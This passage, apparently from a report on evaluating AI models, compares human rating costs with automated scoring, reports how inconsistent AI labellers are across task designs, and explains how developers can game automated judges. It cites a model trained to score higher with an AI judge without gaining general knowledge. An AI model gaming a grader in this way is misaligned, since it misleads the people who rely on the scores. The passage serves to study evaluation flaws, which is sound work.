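Rating one model with HUMAINE would cost about £2,500, assuming about 1,100 comparisons at £2.25 each and excluding Prolific's fees and running costs. That is affordable for a finished model, but rating 50 trial versions would cost about £124,000. Automated scores are clearly cheaper at that scale, and they are also faster.

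Repeating a task in exactly the same way can overstate how consistent an AI model's labels are. Reiter and colleagues had seven AI models label the 3,000 tweets from Kern's study of screen layouts. When a model repeated the task in the same way, the median agreement was 0.91 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It fell to 0.76 when the researchers made reasonable changes to the task, such as presenting six tweets at once. Median agreement with the majority view of human labellers was 0.54. The share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53%, depending on the model and the design.

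People's labels had also changed with the layout, but less. In comparable conditions, the AI labels varied between designs 1.4 times as much as the human ones for offensive language and 1.9 times as much for hate speech. Some changes had opposite effects on people and models, so testing an instruction on people won't show how a model will respond to it. The models' confidence scores also didn't reliably identify the labels that disagreed with people's. Reiter and colleagues recommend trying at least two reasonable designs and several models before trusting a percentage. Rankings may be less affected than percentages if every answer goes through the same set-up and the set-up doesn't favour one model's style.

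Developers can game any method, but an automated judge lets them test thousands of changes at any hour. Singh and colleagues trained a model on Arena data and showed that it could score much better with an AI judge without gaining any general knowledge. OpenAI says it built its political bias test for both training and testing its models. If it trains on the grader's scores, later improvements may partly reflect quirks of the grader rather than less bias, and OpenAI would need ratings from a separate sample of people to tell the difference.

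The same problem arises when a developer uses a judge only to choose among finished versions. The version with the highest score will often be one that the judge has overrated, for the same reason that the top scorer among several identical models on Arena gets too high a score. New ratings from people will usually be less favorable than the judge's score.
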